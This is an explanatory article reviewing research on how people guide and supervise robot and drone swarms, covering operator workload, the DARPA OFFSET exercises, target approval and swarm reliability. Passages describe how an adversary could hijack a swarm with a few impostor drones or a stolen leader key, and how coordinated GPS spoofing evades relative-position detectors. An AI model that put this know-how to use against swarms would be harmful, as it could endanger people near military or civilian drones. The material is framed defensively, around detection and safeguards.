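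A few unrecognised leaders can be enough to guide a group. Simulations of animal groups showed in 2005 that only a very small proportion of a group needs to know where to go for the whole group to travel there accurately, and that this proportion shrinks as the group grows. The others don't need to know which individuals are informed, and the informed ones don't need to know whether they are in the majority. A larger group may still need more guides in total. If, to use invented figures, a group of 10 needed three guides and a group of 200 needed ten, the share would fall from 30 per cent to 5 per cent while the number of guides more than tripled.

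An operator might therefore be able to turn a large swarm through radio contact with a handful of members, even if jamming cuts off the rest. An enemy could do the same by taking over a few members, or by slipping a few lookalike drones into a swarm whose members watch their neighbours, without breaking into the others. Members that follow any neighbour cannot exclude an impostor. Members that follow recognised leaders can check for one, for example by a cryptographic signature on the leader's marker, but anyone who stole the key could then turn the swarm very quickly. The animal simulations may overstate the risk of hijacking, because a real swarm could limit how far any neighbour can pull a member off its task.

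Another way is to change what attracts the members, for instance by placing virtual beacons that they treat as part of their surroundings. A third is to change numbers in the members' rules, such as the distance they keep from one another. Barca (2026), in *A review of human swarm interaction*, calls this the most indirect form of guidance, because the effect depends on how the members then interact.

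Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Swarm Interaction*, compared beacons with a more direct method, in which operators selected a group of robots on the screen and gave it a behaviour. Thirty-two people directed simulated swarms of 50 to 200 robots on a search task. Selecting groups generally worked better and scaled better to large swarms. In principle, beacons have the advantage of affecting any robot that comes near, so an operator can mark a detour round an obstacle once and leave it there. In open terrain, however, simple swarms with no operator did better than swarms directed by people. The operators were more useful among obstacles, which sharply reduced the simple swarms' performance but not the operators'.

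It is harder to decide how strongly a beacon should attract robots. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019) simulated a swarm that chooses a site much as honeybees choose a nest. Robots explore from a hub, return to advertise what they have found, and settle on a site when enough of them favour it. A weak beacon attracted only exploring robots that happened to pass, while a strong one also drew robots out of the hub and made them ignore every site outside its range.

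The researchers first simulated a stubborn operator with false information. This operator could make the swarm choose any site, however poor, with strong beacons, but with weak ones the swarm more often chose the best site. In another simulation, the best site was surrounded by traps that the operator did not know about. The swarm lost at most 21 per cent of its robots with weak beacons and at least 80 per cent with strong ones.

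The results changed when real people placed the beacons. Thirty-six participants each ran three missions with 100 robots and strong beacons. One group could place eight beacons at once, another could place only one, and a third had one beacon plus software that limited how many robots the beacon could call out. The map was accurate in one mission, left out the best site in another, and gave wrong quality ratings in the third. The table shows how many runs out of 12 ended with the swarm choosing the best site.

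| Operator's influence | Accurate map | Best site missing | Wrong ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight beacons | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| One beacon | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| One beacon with software limit | 9 | 4 | 5 |

With no operator, the swarm chose the best site in 34 per cent of runs, so on average people helped. When the map was accurate, one beacon did better than eight. Four of the 12 swarms with eight beacons never settled on a site, a failure Ashcraft and colleagues had seen operators cause by placing too many beacons. When the map was wrong, eight beacons did best, apparently because participants used them to explore and check what the map showed. The software limit had worked well with simulated operators but did worst overall with people, who sometimes had too little influence to break a tie between two similar sites.

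Each combination had only twelve runs, and the amount of influence made a significant difference only in combination with the quality of the map. But the problem with limiting influence is likely to be general, because a limit that weakens a mistaken or hostile order also weakens a correct one, and software can't easily tell them apart.

An outsider may be able to guide a swarm without access to its radios. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) covers swarms that nobody can command directly. A person guides them through a single helper robot, as a shepherd uses a dog. Ready-made herding manoeuvres produced better results than steering the helper by hand and meant less work for the operator. The researchers still want tests on physical robots, because animal groups and hostile drone swarms may have constraints that simple models leave out.

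### When it is better to wait

An operator who looks after several independent robots usually tries to get back to each one quickly, since a neglected robot's performance tends to fall. A swarm, however, can benefit from being left alone after an order. Its members need time to agree on a heading or a formation, and a second order may disturb them before they finish. Researchers call this benefit **neglect benevolence**.

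Suppose an operator orders three robots north, and faulty compasses send them 40 degrees to the left, 10 to the right and 60 to the right. If all three can detect one another, averaging their headings once puts them all on a heading 10 degrees right of north. But if the operator sees the initial scatter and repeats the order at once, each robot goes back to its own faulty reading and they scatter again.

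In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues tested a larger version of this. Twenty-one people each guided 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square to find 40 targets. A target counted only when at least six robots detected it at the same time, so a scattered swarm found little. Participants could stop the robots, give them a heading, or switch on a rule that kept neighbours between 1.5 and 3 metres apart. Each robot received the heading with a random error, often tens of degrees, and then averaged its heading with its neighbours' every two seconds.

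Each person did the task three times: with no delay, with a ten-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where each robot would be. With the delay, people had to wait 20 seconds to see what an order had done. The connectivity score in the table is zero when the swarm has split and higher when it is better connected.

| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
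|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity score | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

People who had to wait gave fewer commands, and their swarms held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence, because every new heading brought back errors that took several rounds of averaging to remove. But with the delay alone, the swarms found significantly fewer targets, and with the prediction they found about as many as with no delay. The experiment therefore supports waiting as a way to keep a swarm together, but gives much weaker support for waiting as a way to improve the mission. The benefit would probably be smaller for robots with good compasses, which would have less error to average out.

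Operators who often used the spacing rule kept the swarm better connected and covered more ground than those who used it less, but their robots' headings strayed further from the ordered heading. Both groups found about the same number of targets.

In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) defined the idea mathematically. Roughly, a system shows neglect benevolence if an order given at some moments produces a worse result than the same order given later. They proved that a class of linear systems shows it, including groups whose speed falls in proportion to the distance left to travel, and devised a method for calculating the best moment to give the order.

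A simple case shows how waiting can save time. Suppose a group is heading for a point 100 metres away and slows as it approaches, so that after $t$ minutes it has covered

$$x(t)=100\,(1-e^{-t})$$

metres. Just after it sets off, the operator learns that it should go to the 80-metre mark instead. If the operator redirects it immediately, it starts slowing for the nearer point and needs about 4.4 minutes to come within a metre. If the operator lets it continue towards the old point and redirects it after 1.6 minutes, it is already there. But if the operator waits three minutes, the group overshoots to 95 metres, and the whole trip takes 5.7 minutes.

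A controller that braked later would remove most of this effect, so neglect benevolence depends partly on how engineers write the rules. Orders to real swarms are harder to time because the members follow different paths. In one of Sycara's examples, the swarm's goal changes during the mission. If the operator redirects the swarm immediately, it splits and only four robots arrive, but if the operator waits, they all arrive. In another, the robots are changing formation, and the best time to give an order is at 20.6 seconds, while 10.0 seconds is too early.

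Nobody could work out by eye the best time to switch a swarm between formations, but Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people could learn to approximate it with practice. They also found that displays could help by showing the quantities on which the members were converging. An interface might also estimate whether the swarm is ready for another order. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests using the time since the last human intervention, how accurately the members are following the ordered direction, and how well the group is holding together.

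### Why stopping and steering need different tests

If a prompt correction can split a swarm, an operator's quick reaction is not always safe, though this depends on the command. In Walker and colleagues' simulation, the stop command switched off the motors. The robots didn't have to agree on anything, so it made no difference whether the swarm had settled. Engineers testing this kind of command need to check whether every robot receives the signal and how far each one travels before it halts, in the worst conditions the mission might bring.

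How a swarm responds to a new heading depends on its state when the order arrives. A steering command that works every time on a settled swarm might fail two seconds after another order. Testers therefore have to give the same order at many intervals after the previous one and record whether the swarm splits, how long it takes to settle and where it ends up.

A fixed-wing drone cannot halt in the air, so its stop button has to steer it, making it circle, land or fly home while the drones avoid one another. If half of them miss the signal, the stop command splits the swarm. The button therefore needs to be tested as both a stop command and a steering command.

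The best time to give a command, if the aim is to keep the swarm in order, may be too late for safety. In Sycara's formation example, the best time came 10.6 seconds after the early command, and an aircraft flying at 20 metres per second would cover 212 metres in that time. If it is heading for a village, the operator should turn it away immediately and accept a scattered swarm.

### Orders in ordinary language

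All these orders must reach the machines in a form they can execute. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli quote the researcher Ilachinski on how hard it is to design a suitable language, which must be precise enough to produce unambiguous behaviour but simple enough for an operator who is not a programmer. Large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, could translate the operator's ordinary speech into machine instructions. The Pentagon is pursuing this approach with its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator.

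Suppose an operator says, "Search the north bank until half past two, but keep away from the village." Speech recognition turns the sound into text. The language model then fills in a form with a behaviour, an area in map coordinates, an excluded area and an end time. Ordinary software sends the form to the swarm, whose members divide the work as they would for any other order. In this design the model doesn't control any aircraft directly, but the swarm's behaviour depends on what the model enters in the form.

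This adds errors that a menu would not. The speech software may transcribe the time wrongly. The model may choose the wrong one of two villages, or leave out the exclusion. The operator did not say how far "away" is, so the model has to supply a distance, which the operator may never see. It may also translate the same sentence differently another time. Software would reject a garbled command, but these mistakes are harder to catch because each can produce a valid order for the wrong mission.

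One safeguard is to let the model only combine stored behaviours with places on an agreed map. It then cannot invent a manoeuvre, though it can still pick the wrong one. Separate software, which the model cannot change, can reject any order that would send the swarm outside the permitted area or into a no-go zone. The operator can also check the result before it takes effect. Showing the search area on a map is better than reading the sentence back, because the sentence would sound right even if the model had chosen the wrong village.

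Barca describes field tests of an interface that let operators sketch commands for a large swarm of air and ground vehicles on a flat map. They marked no-go zones through an augmented-reality headset, which could also take voice commands. Drawing a line round a village makes clear which village the operator means.

A model could also report how confident it is in its translation. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* raises the open question of how to present such scores so that they support human judgement without replacing it. A single score of 95 per cent for the whole order could hide that almost all the doubt concerns the village. Separate scores for each item would be more useful, provided the operator had time to read them.

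Every check adds delay, which may be acceptable when an operator is planning a search but not when aircraft are approaching people. An emergency stop should therefore bypass the language model and send the same fixed signal every time.

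## How many machines one person can supervise

Every order, check and correction takes some of the operator's time, which limits how many machines one person can supervise. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. Olsen and Goodrich proposed the measure in 2003. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) explains how to calculate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot performs acceptably unattended, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to attend to it.

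Suppose a robot can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. After attending to the first robot, the operator has 120 seconds before it needs help again, which is enough time to attend to six others. Counting the first robot gives seven:

$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}}+1=\frac{120}{20}+1=7$$

With an eighth robot, each would wait 140 seconds for its turn and perform badly for the last 20. Even seven is optimistic, because the formula assumes that robots need help one at a time. If two get stuck at the same moment, one has to wait.

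Engineers can raise fan-out by making robots more independent or orders quicker to give. In this example, doubling the neglect time or halving the interaction time would raise it from 7 to 13. Taranta and colleagues cite earlier research in which one person could command eight to twelve robots at once, but only a few aircraft if the aircraft could not plan their own paths and avoid obstacles.

### When one order moves the whole group

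The formula fits robots that work independently, each needing its own share of attention, but it fits less well when the robots' tasks are linked. Taranta and colleagues describe two vehicles pushing the corners of a box. The operator has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight, so two vehicles take more than twice the work of one.

In a swarm, the operator's work can grow more slowly than the number of robots, because one order can move them all. If an order takes 20 seconds to give and keeps a group of 50 robots working acceptably for the next 120 seconds, the operator can supervise seven groups, or 350 robots. With 500 robots in each group, the operator could supervise 3,500 with the same number of orders, so the number of robots no longer measures the work. Neglect time, which is the 120 seconds in this example, also means something different for a swarm, because a swarm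 may perform better if the operator leaves it alone for a while after an order.

The number of individual faults still grows with the size of the swarm. If each of the 350 robots needed 30 seconds of help once an hour, the operator would have 10,500 seconds of work in every 3,600-second hour. At that rate, helping 120 robots would take all of the operator's time. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, consider setting a universal limit impractical, because fan-out varies so much with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

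### The OFFSET field exercises

The best field evidence comes from OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a DARPA programme that tested mixed swarms of small aircraft and ground vehicles in mock towns. In its last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one operator on Northrop Grumman's team controlled 174 vehicles at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, but Taranta and colleagues reported no measurements of that person's workload. The workload measurements come from the other team, led by Raytheon BBN, whose swarms were mostly smaller, so the exercise doesn't show that one person can comfortably supervise 174 vehicles.

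The vehicles searched streets and buildings for printed tags that stood for hostile fighters, bombs, intelligence and important targets. They then had to reach and deal with some of these, while other tags could disable vehicles by radio. Cameras could read the tags easily. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, acknowledge that a swarm recognising real objects might make more mistakes and give its operator more work.

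Raytheon's operator could not see the swarm directly and worked in a virtual-reality model of the town. The operator started a prepared plan in stages, followed its progress, and assigned further tasks, such as inspecting a building. Central software could choose suitable vehicles nearby. In a statement from Oregon State University, Adams compared the operator to an American football quarterback, who picks a play and makes minor adjustments to it.

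How often the operator intervened varied greatly. On 16 November, when important visitors were watching, the opening plan issued eight tasks, each to several vehicles. Many vehicles blocked one another as they left the launch area. Operators usually let the vehicles clear the jam on their own, but that day the operator began giving extra orders within minutes to get the swarm moving. About twenty minutes into the mission, the operator issued 14 tasks in roughly a minute. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) examines the problem of the cramped launch area and describes the system as designed for one operator and up to 250 vehicles.

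To measure workload, the researchers recorded the operators' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and software turned the readings into a score every five seconds. A score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable scores (about 3 per cent) reached that level, compared with 70 of 432 (16 per cent) in the first 35 minutes of the visitors' day.

These figures are rough. Both operators had helped develop the system and worked on the project for four years, so newcomers might have struggled more. The scoring software was trained on data from people supervising a single simulated aircraft. The headset also left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used a standard value for visual demand, which one of the two operators considered the largest part of the workload.

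Faults seem to have contributed more to the overload than the number of vehicles did. The longest spell of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It came after repeated network failures, while the operator was trying to get orders through to 30 simulated vehicles. Later in the same shift, more than 100 simulated vehicles were at work and the scores mostly stayed normal.

The operators' accounts fit this. Both said choosing vehicles one by one added to their workload. One felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose. It mixed real vehicles with simulated ones, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the crew. The same operator described "flying blind" at another point, when the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date.

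### Vehicles launched and vehicles at work

Reports of swarm size often mix up the number of vehicles a team sets out, the number it launches during a mission and the number working at any one moment. On the visitors' day, Raytheon's team set out 91 real vehicles and launched 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many more than once. The number working fell steeply soon after the start because the tags disabled so many.

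Short battery life makes the difference larger, because the quadcopters could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes. If 80 of them each made one 15-minute flight, spread evenly over two hours, only ten would be in the air at a time.

C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* (2022) reported that Raytheon's system let one operator control 130 physical and 30 simulated drones. However, Adams and colleagues give vehicle counts for only one shift with that many physical vehicles, and two operators shared it. They had 140 physical and 50 simulated vehicles available that day and launched 110 of them.

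Northrop Grumman's figure of 174 refers to vehicles in use at the same time. But poor navigation kept its ground vehicles from entering buildings reliably, so the team mostly did reconnaissance. When hardware or automation failed, the operator sometimes could not give the swarm new work, and vehicles stood idle. Idle vehicles can count towards the number one person controls while adding almost nothing to that person's workload.

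### Approving targets one at a time

Giving one order to many machines saves time only if the operator doesn't have to make a separate decision about each machine. Suppose 50 drones each nominate one target every ten minutes, and the operator must approve or reject each target. The operator has 12 seconds per decision, or six seconds with 100 drones.

If the swarm nominates 50 targets every ten minutes and each decision takes 30 seconds, the operator can deal with only 20 of them in that time. After an hour, 180 would be waiting. The operator could then let targets escape, check them less carefully or let the swarm proceed without approval.

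Even an operator who needs only ten seconds per nomination would fall behind at times, because nominations would not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, queueing theory gives an average wait of 25 seconds before the operator starts on each one. A truck moving at 10 metres per second would travel 250 metres in that time. The operator would also spend 500 of every 600 seconds on approvals, leaving little time to supervise the rest of the mission.

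Approving targets in batches would reduce the number of decisions, but it works only when the targets belong together. One careful check might be enough for five trucks in a convoy. If the trucks are in five different towns, approving them all at once skips most of the checking.

### What the operator sees

The speed and quality of an operator's decisions depend partly on the display. In *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to each direct simulated drones in two eight-minute searches for casualties. The drones sent back blurry images, and participants judged whether each showed a person. One group had only these images, while the other could send another drone for a sharper one but had to wait for it.

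| | Blurry images only | Sharper images on request |
|---|---|---|
| Images judged | 720 | 656 |
| Judged correctly | 524 (73%) | 570 (87%) |
| Real casualties dismissed | 83 | 49 |
| Average workload rating | 4.14 | 4.84 |

The sharper images took more time and effort but prevented many mistakes. Abioye and colleagues considered the two groups' overall performance similar, but their score gave speed about twice the weight of accuracy. That weighting would be hard to justify for a swarm that nominates targets for attack.

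Participants judged an average of 11.5 images in 16 minutes, or one every 83 seconds, which is far slower than one decision every 12 seconds. The average includes the time the drones needed to find things, so it doesn't measure how quickly people can decide. Reported workload did not differ significantly between missions with eight images and missions with twelve. But even the busier missions had only one image every 40 seconds, so this result is weak evidence that workload would stay the same at much faster rates.

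Displays also differ in whether they show each member or the group as a whole. In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) compared results from 56 people who supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones as the groups chose new sites. Half saw every drone as a coloured dot. The other half saw one symbol per group, with four parts that each grew brighter as more drones entered the state it represented, such as exploring or favouring a site. People who used the group display performed better overall, and their performance varied less with individual ability. However, the two halves took part in separate experiments at different universities, so the display may not fully explain these results.

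Earlier results conflict. Roundtree and colleagues report that group displays had done worse when people steered a swarm to a goal while avoiding something, but as well or better when bandwidth varied. In earlier work by Abioye and colleagues, people preferred a heatmap of the whole swarm for large swarms and urgent tasks, but preferred to see individual drones when looking for faults. These preferences may explain the conflict, and they suggest that an operator may need both displays.

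The number of robots on the screen can also change during a mission. To test how such changes affect people, Hunt and colleagues showed participants seven-second videos of drones flocking across a map. One drone vanished partway through, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload. In the first study, 16 people watched groups of 4 to 20 drones, and the group size either stayed the same or changed by two between videos. In the second, 18 people watched groups of 8 to 24, and the size either stayed the same or changed by 4 to 16.

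After small increases, people rated their workload the same as or lower than when the number had not changed. After small decreases, they rated it the same or higher, as if some of the earlier effort lingered. Neither effect appeared after changes of eight or more, which the researchers think may have reset people's attention. But accuracy fell after these larger increases and improved slightly after the larger decreases.

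The results suggest that a team should add reinforcements in small batches if it can. An operator can't control the size of losses, since an enemy may destroy many drones at once. The evidence is thin, because the researchers call the results for small changes modest and report no significance tests. Software could usually detect a missing drone anyway, and the participants didn't have to give orders or solve problems.

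### Sharing and reducing the work

One remedy is to split the swarm between operators. Raytheon's two operators did this on 18 November, with one taking the west side of the town and the other the east. The workload of the western operator, who felt that sharing had helped, never reached the overload level. The eastern operator, whose workload the researchers didn't measure, felt busier. The two operators had to talk more, and near the boundary it was hard to tell whose order had caused what. Neither could see the other's orders until they were issued. The western operator's low workload scores are weak evidence for sharing, because communication failures interrupted the shift and this operator spent part of it waiting.

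Two operators are therefore unlikely to supervise twice as many robots as one. In the first example, one operator could supervise seven robots. If coordination between two operators added ten seconds to every interaction, each could supervise only five, and together they would manage ten instead of fourteen.

Another remedy is to divide the work by role. In Northrop Grumman's team, a commander chose the plan, the operator turned it into orders, and an engineer monitored the network and the vehicles' condition. This let the operator focus more on the swarm as a whole. One opening plan used only nine tasks to send out every available vehicle. A field operations officer and eight or nine others prepared vehicles, recovered them and handled safety. The 174 vehicles therefore had one operator but a team of 12 or 13 people, which is about 14 vehicles per person. Taranta and colleagues expect better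 technology to reduce the need for field staff.

More roles also mean more conversation. Both of Raytheon's operators said that talking to colleagues added to their workload, and one singled out a colleague who switched rapidly between asking for information and asking for new tasks. Teams could reduce this workload by agreeing who may interrupt the operator and for what reasons.

The swarm could also take over more decisions when the operator is busy. Barca distinguishes systems by whether the operator, the software or both can decide when this happens. Leaving it to the operator gives them another decision to make when they are already busy, but letting the software decide takes authority away from them. An operator with nothing to do, however, may lose track of the mission.

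Alerts let the operator stop watching everything at once. Roundtree and colleagues cite a reconnaissance experiment in which a combination of colours, messages, speech and vibration helped people respond to signals faster and with less workload, at 99.9 per cent accuracy. Raytheon's system used sounds for important events and a voice to announce failed tasks. But if a network failure affects 100 members, 100 separate alerts would overwhelm the operator, so software should report it as a single problem. Designers also have to know in advance which conditions should trigger an alert.

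Summaries give the operator less to read but can hide a single drone that is going wrong. If one of 100 drones strays 500 metres to the east while the others hold their places, the group's average position moves by only five metres. A better summary would also show the drone furthest from its assigned place and let the operator inspect it. This would fail if the drone's own position estimate were wrong, because the display would show it where it should be. Comparing its reported position with where its neighbours detect it could reveal the error.

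## When a group is more dependable than one machine, and when it is less

If one drone in a hundred strays unnoticed, a mapping flight may lose nothing, but an armed swarm may kill someone. A hundred drones can therefore be far more dependable than one when the task tolerates some failures, but far less dependable when every drone has to behave correctly.

### What counts as failure

Suppose a search succeeds if at least 80 of 100 drones keep working, and each drone has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. Suppose also that the drones fail independently, that any 80 will do, and that a failed drone does no harm to the others. If each of $N$ members works with probability $p$, the chance that at least $k$ of them work is

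$$P=\sum_{i=k}^{N}\binom{N}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{N-i}$$

This search has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, so the group is much more dependable than any of its members. This is because on average 90 drones survive and the search needs only 80. If it needed 90, the chance of success would be 58 per cent, and if it needed 95, about 6 per cent.

A larger group can also be less dependable. In the table, the requirement stays at 80 per cent of members while the reliability of each member varies.

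| Chance that each member works | One machine alone | At least 8 of 10 | At least 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 56% |
| 70% | 70% | 38% | 1.6% |

In a large group, the share of members that work stays close to the average. As the group grows, success becomes almost certain if that average is comfortably above the share the task requires, and failure becomes almost certain if it is below.

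The sum is different when a single mistake counts as failure. Suppose each of 100 armed drones has a 0.001 chance of striking something it should not during a mission, again independently. If $q$ is that chance, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is

$$1-(1-q)^N=1-0.999^{100}\approx 9.5\%$$

One drone would make such a mistake in one mission out of 1,000, but at least one drone in the swarm would make it in about one mission out of every ten or eleven. To bring the swarm's risk down to one in 1,000, each drone would have to be about a hundred times safer.

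Spare drones therefore make it more certain that the search will have its 80 working members, but they also make a wrongful strike more likely. With 200 drones instead of 100, the chance of a wrongful strike rises to 18 per cent. A commander could reduce this risk by arming only a few drones. If ten carry weapons, the chance falls to about 1 per cent, however many unarmed drones fly with them.

### Faults that members share

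Both calculations assume that members fail independently. A common-cause failure is one fault, such as a software error, that disables or misleads many members at once. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a fault that stops the whole search, and the earlier figures hold whenever it does not occur, the chance of success is

$$0.95\times 0.999\approx 94.9\%$$

Adding drones can bring the second number closer to 1 but does not change the first, so the chance of success cannot exceed 95 per cent.

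Giving members different equipment may help, but only if the swarm can do its task without the members that share a fault. Suppose half the drones use one navigation system and half use another, and each system has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing. If the task needs only 40 working drones, either half can usually do it alone, and the chance of success rises to about 99.7 per cent. If the task needs 80, both systems have to work, and the chance falls to about 90 per cent.

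A shared fault changes how many wrongful strikes are likely to happen at once. If the 0.001 chance belongs to one error in software that all 100 drones run, the chance of any wrongful strike is only 0.1 per cent, but all 100 drones may then strike wrongly. The average is 0.1 wrongful strikes per mission whether the faults are independent or shared, but independent faults mostly cause them one at a time over many missions, while a shared fault can cause 100 in a single mission.

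Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, give the lack of a common-mode failure point as one reason to call swarms robust. A swarm without a leader lacks one obvious weak point, but its members may still run the same software and rely on the same satellites. GPS jamming made 46 drones fall during a show in Hong Kong, according to a news report cited in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026). Drones in a light show are not necessarily a swarm, but jamming could bring down self-organising drones with the same receivers just as easily.

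False signals can be harder to notice than jamming. Suppose two drones are 50 metres apart, and an attacker's signals slowly shift the position that each one calculates until both are wrong by 10 metres in the same direction. Their calculated positions are still 50 metres apart, which matches the distance they measure by radio, so comparing the two reveals no error. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, show that any check based only on relative positions will miss this kind of shift. They reproduced one published detector in simulation, and it flagged such an attack only 1.7 per cent of the time, below its 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

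A monitor that compares each drone's satellite position with its motion sensors can raise an alarm, but it cannot determine where the swarm is. To find its position, the swarm needs some members with an outside reference, such as a camera that recognises landmarks or a link to a fixed radio beacon. When some drones had such references, Park and Yoo's method located the others with a median error of 0.39 metres, while the satellite error was about 10 metres.

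Here too, group size has mixed effects. When only three drones had a reference, the error for the drones furthest from them grew from 14.5 metres in a group of 16 to 37.2 metres in a group of 128. But earlier work that Park and Yoo cite found that one transmitter can shift at most nine receivers together without distorting their formation, and neighbours can detect that distortion. Park and Yoo tested their method only in simulations, and it fails if an attacker corrupts most of the references.

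### Robots that are only partly broken

The first calculation also assumed that a failed drone does the others no harm. Winfield and Nembrini questioned this by listing six possible robot faults and working out how each would affect five behaviours of a wirelessly connected swarm. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one. A robot that failed completely did the group the least harm, because the others went round it. The most serious fault was a motor failure that left everything else working, because the robot stayed in contact with its neighbours. They were programmed to keep together, so it could hold them back like an anchor.

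Winfield and Nembrini also tried a simple model in which the swarm fails if any robot becomes an anchor or if all of them fail completely. If each robot has a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming an anchor and a 10 per cent chance of failing completely, one robot is 89.9 per cent reliable, a swarm of three is 99.6 per cent reliable and a swarm of a hundred is only 90.5 per cent reliable. They warn against taking the best size of three or four literally, since the behaviour they studied needs more robots than that. The model also assumes that one anchor always stops the swarm, although their simulations suggested that a swarm can sometimes pull free.

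Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the effect on ten small wheeled robots. The robots had to move as a group towards an infrared beacon that none of them could locate alone, because each could sense only whether the beacon's light reached it. Robots at the front blocked the light from those behind. The programmers made lit robots keep slightly further from their neighbours than shaded ones did, and this difference moved the group towards the beacon as long as it had at least five robots.

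The researchers then made robots fail on purpose and timed how long the last of the moving robots took to get clear of the failed ones.

| Failure | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass the same point) | 328 seconds |
| One robot fails completely | 387 seconds |
| Two robots fail completely | 453 seconds |
| One robot loses only its motors | 879 seconds |
| Two robots lose only their motors | 1,279 seconds, but the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

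A robot with dead motors still sent out its infrared signal, so its neighbours kept turning back towards it. Sometimes the group escaped but left a healthy robot circling the broken one.

To estimate what would happen in larger swarms, Bjerknes and Winfield used the same formula as in the search example, but with values for $p$ and $k$ that depend on the swarm's size. Robots fail on average once in eight hours, a figure from an earlier study of 13 robots. The swarm copes as long as no more than a tenth of its members fail before it gets clear. Larger swarms of this type move more slowly and have further to go to leave a broken robot behind, so the time to get clear grows in proportion to the number of robots, at 87.9 seconds per robot. If $T$ is the average time between failures and $t$ the time to get clear,

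$$p=e^{-t/T},\qquad t=87.9\,N\ \text{seconds},\qquad k=0.9\,N$$

The following figures come from putting different sizes into the model.

| Robots | Time to get clear | Failures expected in that time | Failures the swarm can bear | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 100 | 147 minutes | 26 | 10 | almost 0 |

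Doubling the size of a swarm doubles both the number of robots that can fail and the time in which they can fail. The expected number of failures therefore roughly quadruples, while the number the swarm can tolerate only doubles. More reliable robots let the swarm grow larger before this becomes a problem. If each robot fails once every 24 hours instead of every eight, the swarm can have 70 members instead of 20 before its reliability falls to 90 per cent.

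There is little reason to trust the exact sizes. Bjerknes and Winfield tested only ten robots, and they acknowledge that the one-tenth limit may not hold for larger groups. The model also treats every failure as the worst kind. The anchoring effect does not carry over directly to aircraft, because a drone whose motors stop will fall out of the group. However, a drone that can fly only slowly might still hold back neighbours that try to stay with it.

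The experiment is much stronger as a counterexample. One clear case is enough to refute the assumption, often made by researchers, that swarms are robust and can grow without limit simply because they have many members and no leader. Some swarms do tolerate failures well, however. *Fast Uniform Dispersion of a Crash-prone Swarm* (2019) describes robots that spread out to cover an unknown area, and their performance declined only gradually as more of them crashed. The robots in that task don't have to keep together, so a broken one is less likely to hold others back.

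The order of the work can also matter. *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) works through an example in which 25 robots collect and deliver items. The swarm tolerated three robots that could not communicate and two that could not pick anything up, but it could not tolerate even one that was unable to deliver. The items had to arrive in a fixed order, so a robot stuck with one item held up all the later ones.

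### Finding and replacing broken members

Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that large swarms would need something like an immune system, in which members detect faulty neighbours and act against them. Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, likewise argues that adding robots cannot fix the harm done by partly broken ones.

Many later tests of fault tolerance still remove robots completely, which is usually the easier case. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* reports that physical robots replaced failed members, including the one in charge, and that a simulated swarm of 65 reorganised itself after heavy losses. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* also treats failed robots as absent, and cautions that its tests do not guarantee performance in the worst case. These results suggest that a swarm can survive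 losses, but they are weak evidence about how it copes with a member that stays in the group and misbehaves.

Such a member is hard to detect because it may look healthy in most respects. In one early method, inspired by fireflies, robots flash in sync and can remove any robot that stops flashing, but a robot with dead motors may go on flashing. *Bugs with Features* (2025) notes the same weakness in methods that rely on messages, and instead has robots watch their neighbours' movements with cameras. A robot that sees a neighbour moving too slowly can mark it as faulty and stop treating it as a normal member of the group.

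Another option is to deal with gradual wear before it disables a robot. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) applies this approach, called predictive maintenance, to swarms. In almost all the cases tested, it worked as well as or better than waiting for robots to fail. It would not help against sudden faults, and a swarm over hostile territory may have nowhere to go for repairs.

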